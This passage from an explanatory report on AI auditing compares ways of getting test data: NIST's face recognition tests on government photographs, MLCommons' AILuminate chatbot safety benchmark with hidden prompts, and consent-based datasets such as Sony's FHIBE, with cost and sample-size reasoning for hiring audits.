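McGregor and Hostetler tell this as a success story, but the first firm to pay might influence which jobs and groups the test includes. Its competitors would then have to do well on a test built around its product. A regulator could reduce this risk by charging all developers a fee and choosing the authority itself.

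Electrical safety is also easier to test. A charger behaves much the same in every home, and the dangers of heat and high voltage do not change over time. A hiring program may treat applicants for nursing jobs differently from applicants for warehouse jobs, and its developer may update it every month. An authority would need separate data for each use and would have to keep replacing it. If the data had a gap, every product on the market could have the same undetected fault.

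### Government tests on private photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that developers send it, using photographs the developers never see. Ojewale and colleagues list these tests among the few tools that gave auditors controlled access to models or data.

In a 2019 study of demographic differences in face recognition, NIST ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records. Most auditors could not afford a test anywhere near that large. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white.

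NIST had enough photographs to measure rare errors and compare groups, and the records already showed who was in each picture. But official photographs don't reliably show how the software would perform on blurred footage from a shop's camera. The version a developer submits may also differ from the one it sells. The people in the photographs never agreed to take part, and using their pictures without consent would be hard to justify under European privacy law.

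A government can copy this arrangement only where it already holds suitable records. US mortgage data may be suitable, since they include applicants' race and the lender's decision. No government has a comparable archive of conversations in which it knows a chatbot lied.

### Industry tests with a hidden part

Companies can also build a test together and keep part of it secret. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include large AI developers, launched AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots, in December 2024. Its roughly 24,000 prompts covered 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. Half of the prompts were hidden, and the rest were for practice.

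If the 12,000 hidden prompts are spread evenly, there are about 1,000 for each hazard. By the rule of three, a chatbot with no failures on one hazard could still fail on up to 0.3% of similar prompts. That is precise enough to compare products, but not to rule out a rare and very serious failure.

A shared test costs each company much less than building its own, and it reduces the temptation to pick a flattering one. But the companies whose products are tested also belong to the organisation that runs the test, so they have little reason to add a hazard on which all their products do badly. An outside body could choose the hazards and check the hidden prompts for gaps without publishing them.

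### Datasets collected with consent

A tester can also pay people to contribute data and ask them for their age, sex or ethnicity. The tester then doesn't have to guess these traits, and contributors know what they have agreed to. Facebook's deepfake dataset is one example. Another is FHIBE, which Sony released in 2025 for finding bias in image software. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

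The collection is unusually varied, but it averages only about 24 people per country or area. A tester could use it to compare large groups, such as men and women, but not to find out whether software works as well for Kenyans as for Peruvians.

Paying enough people to detect a five-point gap in New York's hiring audits would cost roughly $1.1 million, before the cost of recruiting them and checking their data. The audits compare 14 combinations of race and sex, and each group would need 1,560 people, or nearly 22,000 in all, at an assumed $50 each. A single employer would be unlikely to pay that much for an annual audit, but the sum would be modest if all the users of a popular hiring tool shared it.

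Data from paid contributors may still be unrealistic. People who submit a CV for $50 may take less care over it than people who want a job, and they may have different careers. If contributors later withdraw their consent, the tester may have to delete their data, and then nobody could repeat the original test exactly.

For hiring tools, employers who already use them are probably a cheaper source of data than paid contributors. A regulator could ask for each employer's records separately, including the race and sex of applicants who chose to give them, and have an independent body calculate the results. The body could pool the records to study small groups and still report any employer whose figures were much worse than the average. Paid contributors would then be needed mainly for tools that no employer has used yet.
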